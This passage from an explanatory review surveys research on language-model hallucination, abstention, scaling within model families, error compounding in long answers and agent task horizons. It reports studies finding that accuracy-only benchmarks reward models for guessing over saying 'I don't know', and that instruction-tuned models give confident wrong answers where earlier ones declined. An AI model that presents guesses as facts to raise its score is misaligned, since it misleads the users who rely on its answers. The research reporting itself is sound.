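Nobody can observe R* directly, as Majumdar acknowledges, so the paper looks for signs of it in benchmark scores. It combines published results for code, mathematics and question answering with results from seven writing benchmarks. For each benchmark, Majumdar recorded the best score and whether the first- and fifth-ranked models were too close to tell apart. Majumdar treats scores that close as a sign that progress has stalled. An earlier version of the paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), names seven benchmarks each for code, mathematics and writing, and eight for question answering.

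The best scores on most writing benchmarks were well below the maximum, and all but one of these benchmarks showed strong signs of stalling. The best scores on the mathematics benchmarks that had stalled were all nearly perfect. Among the question-answering benchmarks, models had stalled well short of a perfect score on Natural Questions and QuAC, which Majumdar considers more ambiguous. SimpleQA, which Majumdar considers simpler, had a high best score and fewer signs of stalling.

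This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Writing scores are usually grades from a judge, so a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean the model failed one time in five. The leading models may have similar scores only because their developers are at a similar stage. In question answering, errors in the answer key can produce the same plateau as ambiguous questions, as they do on MMLU. A stronger test would measure ambiguity separately, such as by having several people answer the same prompts independently, and then check whether models stop improving on the prompts where people disagree.

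### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a plausible but false model output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be free of hallucinations, however large or well trained. Its main proof, like the earlier one by Xu and colleagues, uses diagonalization, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

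The proof begins with a numbered list of models, which can include every current language model at every stage of its training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then invents a set of "correct" answers. The correct answer to question 1 is something other than what model 1 gives, the correct answer to question 2 is something other than what model 2 gives, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

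| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the question that shares its number. However long the list of models, none of them escapes.

Xu and colleagues extend the argument from one failure to infinitely many. They choose each correct answer to differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong about every question from its own number onwards. (Mohsin and colleagues state the same result, but the formula in their printed proof only reproduces the plain diagonal.)

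We can infer little about real failure rates from the proof, for two reasons. First, its "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the models, so they need not match the facts of chemistry or an airline's rules. Second, it ignores how often people ask each question. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose half of all prompts are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3 and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but on only about one prompt in a million.

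Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, whatever the correct answers are, enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. The proof doesn't offer a practical method, because it relies on a program that memorizes questions and answers, and there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character strings even using only 26 letters and a space. But it does show that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still have a failure rate near zero.

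Mohsin and colleagues also make an argument that uses a real problem instead of invented answers. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A language model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing ruled out.

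The halting problem also has an R* of 1, because a program and its input determine whether the program stops, but perfect reliability is still impossible. A model could be right about nearly every program that people write, though. The impossibility argument assumes that the model always answers yes or no.

Mohsin and colleagues describe one limit that does depend on model size. A finite model cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, such as dates that follow no pattern. A larger model can store more of them, which is a reason to expect some benefit from scale.

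### Declining to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. They describe a simple system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers whatever these cover and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but they claim that any model that answers some questions outside its training data would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers. They also say that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources such as databases.

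Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum failure rate for base models on arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. The reasoning builds on a statistical method of Turing's, which uses the share of observations that occur only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Here, that share estimates how often the model will be asked about a birthday it has never seen and can only guess.

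This result holds for any training algorithm, so it also applies to a larger model trained on the same text. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining encourages calibration, because a model that is miscalibrated in the relevant way could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The 20 percent is therefore not a minimum for models that have gone through later training.

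Finished models still hallucinate, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to the way benchmarks score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 85 right and 15 wrong on average, which ranks higher than the 80 right and none wrong it would get by declining to guess.

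They propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the instructions. If a mistake loses the model 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident. The guessing model would then score −50 and the cautious one 80. The argument that accuracy scores reward guessing later appeared in *Nature*, in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

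The cautious model never states a falsehood but leaves a fifth of the work undone, so its failure rate is either zero or 20 percent, depending on whether unfinished work counts as failure. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes the same point about the theory, arguing that since a system can trivially avoid hallucination by declining everything, the substantive question is how many inputs it can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some real questions have no available answer. It also lists as a misconception the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucination.

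In practice, models do not yet reliably decline to answer questions they would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

A model also has to detect when context is missing. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error excludes such cases because nothing in the prompt or the reply shows the misunderstanding. Majumdar's theory attributes these failures to missing context. A larger model can't determine which kind of phone the user meant, but it may be better at detecting the ambiguity and responding with a clarifying question.

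## Do bigger models of the same family fail less?

Within one model family, larger models make fewer errors on most tests. The data in two papers mostly agree with this, although their titles suggest the opposite. The gain depends heavily on the kind of error. Larger models recall more facts, but they are not consistently better at detecting when something plausible-sounding does not exist.

### What a family holds constant

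Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, includes models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained all six on the same 36 trillion tokens, with the same vocabulary and a similar network design. Comparing them therefore comes close to changing only N, the number of parameters, in Hoffmann's formula, though training compute is roughly 53 times as high for the largest of the six as for the smallest.

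The 14-billion-parameter model also has fewer layers than the 32-billion-parameter model (40 versus 64). More importantly, Alibaba trained the two differently after pretraining. It trained the models up to 14 billion parameters by distillation, which means teaching them to imitate larger models, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through a longer process that included reinforcement learning. According to the report, distillation takes less compute and works better for small models. So any change in failure rate between 14 and 32 billion parameters could come from the training method instead of the size.

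Retraining a model can reduce its failures more than doubling its size. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, scores in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) correspond to failure rates of 58 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 42 percent for the 4-billion model and 37 percent for the 8-billion model. A retrained version of the 4-billion model fails 30 percent of the time. Compared with the original 4-billion model, the 8-billion model has 13 percent fewer failures and the retrained model has 28 percent fewer.

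Researchers can make these comparisons only when developers disclose model sizes, which in practice means using open models. The leading closed models may behave differently. Many of these studies also switch off extended reasoning before answering, and open models may behave differently with it on.

### Factual errors in long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared 11 open models: the six Qwen3 models, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (7 and 32 billion parameters) and three Llama models from Meta (1, 3 and 8 billion). Each model wrote long factual answers to prompts from three benchmarks: FActScore (64 prompts for biographies), LongFact++ (401 prompts on a wide range of topics) and WildHallucinations (48 prompts about subjects that came up in real chatbot conversations). Half of the subjects in the WildHallucinations sample have no Wikipedia page.

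Anthropic's Claude split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence supporting each one. For WildHallucinations, it used a fixed collection of web pages instead. Unsupported claims count as errors, although some may be true. Chakrabarti did not have people recheck the labels.

The table gives the percentage of claims that had support:

| Qwen3 model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
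|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7 | 37.1 | 16.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 13.4 | 51.7 | 27.4 |
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| 8 billion | 47.5 | 65.0 | 35.8 |
| 14 billion | 67.2 | 68.7 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 65.1 | 75.2 | 37.1 |

On LongFact++, the largest of the three tests, the share of unsupported claims falls with every increase in model size, from 63 percent to 25 percent. Each doubling removes between 13 and 18 percent of the remaining errors. This proportion doesn't decline as the models grow, so returns don't diminish in proportional terms over this range. There is also no sign of a floor, although an error rate of 25 percent is still very high.

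On the other two benchmarks, results stop improving after 14 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence of a floor. The declines are only 2 and 5 points, and chance could explain them because the tests have just 64 and 48 prompts and claims within one answer tend to be right or wrong together. The declines also occur where Alibaba's training method changes. Such declines can also reverse at still larger sizes, as some did on the tasks in *Inverse Scaling*, a collection on which larger models did worse.

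In the OLMo and Llama families, each larger model had more support for its claims on all three benchmarks. But family can matter more than size. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters had support for 76 percent of its biographical claims, compared with 65 percent for a Qwen3 model four times as large.

### How one error leads to another

Chakrabarti found that claims near the end of an answer are more often wrong than claims near the beginning. This pattern was statistically significant in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. Chakrabarti calls the relative increase in errors from the start of an answer to the end "knowledge degradation". On FActScore, it is 6 percent for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 230 percent for the one with 32 billion.

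The proposed mechanism is that a model builds on its own errors. Suppose it is writing a biography and is unsure where the person was born. Software picks one of the likely cities at random, and the choice is wrong. The model then continues from text that contains this city, so it may invent a school there.

Chakrabarti tracked the models' probabilities around the first unsupported claim in each answer. A model's uncertainty about the next token jumps at that point, and half of that increase disappears in less than one token. Its disagreement with a larger model from the same family takes about three to five tokens to fall by half. The model therefore soon appears confident again while it builds on a false premise. This also makes later errors harder to detect. A standard detector, which measures how much repeated answers to the same prompt disagree, gave a signal about 30 percent weaker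 for these follow-on errors than for the first one.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also found that wrong facts and correct facts each tend to come in runs. But these runs don't prove that one error causes the next, because a model may know less about one part of a subject.

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside the smaller one being tested, and adjusted the smaller model's probabilities wherever the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one underrated. The adjustment lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed by an unusually large or small amount, while keeping their average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. In the four models that allowed a proper comparison, the opposite adjustment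 brought little or no benefit. This is fairly good evidence that a few token choices affect many later claims. The size of the effect is less certain, because Chakrabarti reports the best of several settings for each model and used only about 20 answers for each of the Qwen3 and OLMo models.

A second experiment is less convincing. Chakrabarti took pairs of consecutive unsupported claims and adjusted only the text between them, which prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. But the sample included only pairs whose second claim was wrong, so some of those claims would probably have come out right if the model had written them again without the adjustment. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, only half of the claims that follow an error are also errors.

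### Are bigger models less reliable by the end?

The degradation figure makes larger models look worse than they are, because it divides the increase in errors by the initial error rate. Suppose the odds of an error triple over the course of an answer for both a weak model and a strong one. The weak model's error rate rises from 90 percent to 96 percent, a relative increase of 7 percent. The strong model's rises from 10 percent to 25 percent, a relative increase of 150 percent. The strong model's degradation figure is about 20 times as high, even though the odds of an error tripled for both.

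Multiplying the starting error rate by one plus the degradation gives the error rate at the end of an answer. For Qwen3, the start and end rates in percent are:

| Qwen3 model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97 → 99 | 63 → 72 | 89 → 92 |
| 1.7 billion | 90 → 95 | 38 → 57 | 66 → 88 |
| 4 billion | 67 → 92 | 27 → 49 | 59 → 82 |
| 8 billion | 42 → 69 | 21 → 42 | 50 → 87 |
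| 14 billion | 16 → 36 | 19 → 34 | 54 → 70 |
| 32 billion | 14 → 45 | 11 → 28 | 45 → 85 |

The late error rate falls by more than half between the smallest and largest models on FActScore and LongFact++. On WildHallucinations it barely moves, from 92 percent to 85. The same calculation for OLMo and Llama gives a lower late error rate for the largest model than for the smallest on every benchmark. (These rates come from a fitted curve for a typical answer, so they are approximate. A straight-line fit that Chakrabarti also reports for FActScore gives a fall from 93 percent to 43 instead of 99 to 45.)

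The very smallest models seem to deteriorate less within an answer, but there is no clear trend from 4 billion parameters up. On LongFact++, the odds of an error grow by a factor of 1.5 over an answer from the smallest Qwen3 model. For the four models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the factors are 2.7, 2.7, 2.2 and 3.1.

The figures on runs of errors have the same problem as the degradation figure. In the mixed answers, the chance of an error after another error fell from 80 percent in the smallest Qwen3 model to 50 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance of an error after a correct claim fell even faster, from 74 percent to 29. The ratio of the first chance to the second rose from 1.08 to 1.71 only because of that faster fall. Chakrabarti concludes from the higher ratio that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

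The opening of an answer is a worse guide to the rest when the model is larger, though the data don't show that larger models make more errors. Someone who checked the first few claims in a biography by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would find about one in seven unsupported, and might not expect nearly half to be unsupported by the end.

### The 2024 claim about easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper in *Nature*, makes a similar claim in its title but uses "reliable" in a different sense. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text processing, such as extracting the domain from an email address. They phrased each task in 15 different ways and sorted the responses into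 correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning the model did not give an answer. They also estimated how difficult people would expect each question to be.

Larger models with more training after pretraining gave more correct answers, and their results depended less on how questions were phrased. But they still failed on questions that people consider easy. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A user who saw a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly could reasonably assume that it could also add 3,913 and 92, but it might fail. Zhou and colleagues considered a model reliable if users could predict where it would fail, and found almost no range of difficulty in which errors were rare.

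Wrong answers had also replaced avoidant ones. The LLaMA and BLOOM families helped separate the causes because they include pairs of models with the same pretraining, only one of which was further trained to follow instructions. That further training was associated with much less avoidance and many more wrong answers. Scale also played a part, since among models without the further training, those with more training compute gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

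The larger models failed less if responses with no answer count as failures, but not if only wrong answers count. The early models weren't necessarily more cautious, since many of their avoidant responses were irrelevant text rather than considered refusals.

The study did not include models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar errors from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. These hand-picked examples show that the errors still happened, but not how often. The high scores that Kelly and colleagues reported in 2026 come from a different test, but they suggest that errors on easy questions have become much rarer but have not disappeared.

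### Recognizing what does not exist

Newer studies confirm that models often answer when they should decline, and that increasing their size doesn't consistently fix this. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests. Some were for an algorithm that contradicts a mathematical theorem, and others were for code that used a nonexistent package (ready-made software that programmers can add to their own).

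Dasu and colleagues consider OpenAI's two gpt-oss models their cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both models wrote baseless code for 46 percent of the requests. The larger model did so slightly less often than the smaller one when asked for theoretical impossibilities (26 percent against 30), and about equally often when asked for plausible but nonexistent packages and features (80 percent against 79).

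That pair is a less decisive test of size than it seems. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, but the larger uses only 1.4 times as many per token (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion). By contrast, Qwen2.5-Coder models use all of their parameters for every token, and in the same study their failure rate fell from 69 percent at 7 billion parameters to 37 percent at 32 billion.

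Across all 17 models, size reduced failures more on theoretical impossibilities than on nonexistent packages and features. Models with at least 80 billion parameters failed on 32 percent of the impossibilities, compared with 84 percent for models with 7 billion or fewer. For nonexistent packages and features, the rates were 61 and 88 percent. This is probably because many texts explain famous theorems, but none lists every package that doesn't exist. Even the group of largest models invented details for 85 percent of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Attackers can exploit this by publishing malicious software under the invented names.

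Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, ran a broader test with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Averaged over two subsets and four types of question, the Qwen3 models answered as if the invention were real 21 percent of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, then 13, 9 and 7 percent at 4, 8 and 14 billion. At 32 billion, the rate rose to 18 percent. The increase again coincides with the change in Alibaba's training method. This makes the change a more plausible explanation for the other reversals, though nobody has tested it directly.

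The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also failed more often than the 8-billion one, at about 22 percent compared with 8 percent. But the two come from different releases, Llama 3.3 and 3.1, and the smaller model also declined to answer questions about real things more often than most, so its low failure rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline. Newer closed models still fail too. When asked what an invented term meant, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it 42 percent of the time. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing.

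### Steady gains in recall

Size helps more consistently when the facts exist. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right, and another model judged its relevance. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but the others compared its results with human judgments and found 94 percent agreement. The researchers combined the reference check and the relevance rating into a score from 0 to 1.

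Llama models scored 0.08 at 1 billion parameters, 0.32 at 8 billion, 0.61 at 70 billion and 0.64 at 405 billion. Qwen3 models scored 0.05 at 8 billion, 0.23 at 14 billion and 0.29 at 32 billion, so they continued to improve past 14 billion on this task. Later training also affected scores. Llama 3.3 scored 0.45, while Llama 3.1 scored 0.61 with the same 70 billion parameters.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that interpret medical images. Accuracy rose with size in all four families, but by very different amounts. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely helped LLaVA, while going from 4 to 8 billion helped Qwen3-VL considerably more.

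Larger models seem to improve mostly by recalling rarer facts. The genuine references that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models across developers. Answers that showed the model had not recognized the subject fell from 55 percent for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12 percent for larger proprietary ones, while errors of detail fell much less.

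The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on which facts people ask for. Recall is already good on common topics, so further gains are small. There is much more room for improvement on rare topics, but the model size needed grows very quickly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a subject with over a million papers. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32 papers. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising this score to 0.90 through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters. (Their published, rounded constants give about 33 trillion.) They recommend letting the model look up facts this rare.

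## Do small gains per step matter in long tasks?

Small gains per step can matter a great deal in long tasks. If any error ruins the result, a model that makes half as many errors per step can complete tasks about twice as long, even when the improvement is only a fraction of a percentage point. But the tasks must be much shorter if the required success rate is high. Models also tend to become less accurate as a task goes on, partly because earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes, and increasing model size alone has not fixed this.

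### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs an error. As with pass^k, the chances multiply, so its chance of getting H steps right is p^H. To find the longest task it can complete with a success rate of s, set p^H equal to s and solve for H:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length. The table gives it in steps for three success targets:

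| Step accuracy | 50% target | 80% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

At the 50 percent target, raising step accuracy from 90 to 99 percent adds 62 steps to the length of task the model can handle. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, adds 624. On a test of single steps, progress would therefore appear to slow even while the length of task the model could handle grew faster and faster.

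The horizon is roughly proportional to one divided by the step failure rate, so it doubles when the failure rate halves. A horizon that keeps doubling therefore means a step failure rate that keeps halving, which is a constant proportional return. Sinha and colleagues are right that shrinking gains in percentage points can hide this.

A floor on the failure rate per step matters more in long tasks because it limits how long a task can be. If the two series of failure rates from the first section are treated as failures per step, the series that halves repeatedly from 20 percent to 2.5 percent gives horizons of 3, 7, 14 and 27 steps. The series with 2 percentage points that can't be removed gives horizons of 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps, and further investment can't raise its horizon above 34.

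In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue the opposite. On a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he argued that any fixed chance of error per step makes success at a long enough task very unlikely. Both arguments follow from p^H, but LeCun holds the per-step accuracy p fixed and lets the task grow, while Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate fixed and let p improve.

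But a 50 percent success rate is a low target. The model with 99.9 percent step accuracy has a horizon of 693 steps at that target, and only 10 steps if it must succeed 99 percent of the time. Raising the target from 50 to 99 percent divides the horizon by 69 at any step accuracy. To complete the 693-step task 99 times in 100, the model could make only one error in about 69,000 steps.

### Keeping a running total

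Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from this arithmetic, using a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

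The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made an error in more than half of its attempts. With a constant step accuracy of 99 percent, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

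In both families, larger models lasted longer, and the gains showed no sign of flattening. Sinha and colleagues sensibly declined to fit a scaling law, since neither family had more than four sizes. The last step in the Qwen3 series again combines an increase in size with the change in Alibaba's training method. Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors. These affected around 10 percent of samples for most models, and more for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which sometimes wrote out the sum where only the total was allowed. The Gemma3 results make it unlikely that either complication explains the whole trend.

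Why size helps is less obvious, since the task needs no extra knowledge. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when each was a separate task. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models seem to be better at keeping track of where they are. Their advantage doesn't seem to come just from averaging out random slips, since letting a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model vote over several answers helped only a little.

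Reasoning before answering extended the horizon far more than size did. In another version of the test, the model received many words at once and had to give the correct sum at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not manage four words when it had to answer directly. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If steps fail independently, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. (Adding a list of numbers is a task that a network could in principle learn to do in parallel, so this version is a weaker test of long sequences. Sinha and colleagues got similar results with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel.)

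### How past mistakes cause new ones

The running-total experiment also showed that step accuracy falls as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

Accuracy may fall as a conversation gets longer because models handle long text less well. Or earlier mistakes may lead the model to make more, just as it continues other patterns in a text. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

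Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell less in larger models, and very large ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It resembles the way errors multiply within a long factual answer, but here the experimenters controlled the errors directly.

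Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, or because the software removes old reasoning from the conversation, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning texts that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

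Asking a model to think step by step does not replace training it to reason. Gemma3 models given this instruction still made more errors when their history contained errors, although the test is less clean because a realistic history of faulty reasoning is hard to invent. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and sometimes made new errors while checking.

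Outside such artificial tasks, it is harder to tell whether an error caused a later failure, because a difficult task can cause both. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied this problem in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded in 40.1 percent of attempts with no failed actions, and in 6.7 percent of those where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 percent of the text. To find out how much of that gap was caused by having the failures in the text, they paused attempts partway through and inserted one, two or three failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. In both cases, the model then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left.

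The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Turns inserted | Failed actions, a quarter of the way through | Neutral turns, a quarter of the way through | Failed actions, halfway through | Neutral turns, halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. The effect is real but modest, and it doesn't clearly grow with the number of failures. With three failed actions inserted, about two thirds of the loss came from having more text to read. Most of the 33-point gap between clean and error-filled attempts therefore probably has other causes, such as harder tasks, though some of the error-filled attempts contained far more than three failures.

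Wang and colleagues also removed failures from the history. Deleting the latest failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20 points, but this figure comes from a different set of attempts. Deletion also shortens the text, so the gains may not come only from removing failures.

Training can reduce such failures without making the model larger. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for valid actions as well as for completing the task, its overall success in ALFWorld rose to 41.2 percent, compared with 31.2 percent when they rewarded only completion. The share of its history taken up by failures fell from 8.7 to 2.8 percent. Part of the improvement presumably came from wasting fewer actions, so the gain doesn't measure only the benefit of having fewer failures in the history.

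### A study that finds little benefit from size

Mittal (2026) was more pessimistic about scale in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Mittal tested nine models on tasks of up to 32 steps, such as updating account balances, editing a string of letters and following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. Six of the models were open, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters. The correlation between step reliability and the logarithm of model size was 0.36, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Size would then account for about 13 percent of the variation in step reliability.

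A correlation of 0.36 is weak evidence either way when it comes from only six models. They also came from three developers and several generations, so differences in training could easily have hidden the effect of size. Two pairs of models from the same developers give a different impression. These are their success rates at following the hidden chain:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
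|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

The larger models were far ahead at eight steps, but their advantage was gone at 16. All these rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 attempts. The smaller Qwen model's apparent improvement on longer chains is therefore probably noise, but the gaps at eight steps are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

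The choice of measure accounts for more of the disagreement. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes a correlation but makes the horizon ten times longer. Small gains lengthen the horizon this much only when steps are already very reliable. Sinha and colleagues chose steps that nearly every model could do, so small differences in accuracy became large differences in length. In Mittal's study, average step reliability was only 0.61, which gives a horizon of 1.4 steps at the 50 percent target. Raising it to 0.70 would extend the horizon to only 1.9 steps.

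Mittal also infers that because no model reached perfect step reliability, every model must collapse on a long enough task. That is true of any accuracy below 100 percent, even 99.9999, so it is not evidence that the step failure rate has a floor. Mittal's projections are also puzzling. They put success at 42 percent on an eight-step task and 24 percent at 100 steps, but a step reliability of 0.61 would give only 2 percent at eight steps. An average over very unequal models and tasks could decline that slowly, because near-perfect model-task pairs would keep succeeding after the others had failed, but then no single reliability figure would describe all the pairs.

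The studies all found that models get worse during a task. In Mittal's study, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long attempts to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. This decline may overstate the loss of skill. If a wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, those later steps count as errors even when the model does the arithmetic correctly. The scoring used by Sinha and colleagues avoids this problem.

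Two studies seem to disagree about whether shortening the history helps. Showing a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns extended its horizon on the running-total task, while in Mittal's study a shortened history made success decline faster with length. The running-total task requires only the latest total, so the discarded turns contained only distractions and old mistakes. Mittal attributes the faster decline to agents losing their earlier work. A developer who shortens the history therefore has to know which parts the agent still needs.

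### Do agents have a half-life?

Real work has no natural unit of one step, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

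In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon should be about 1/69 of its 50 percent horizon.

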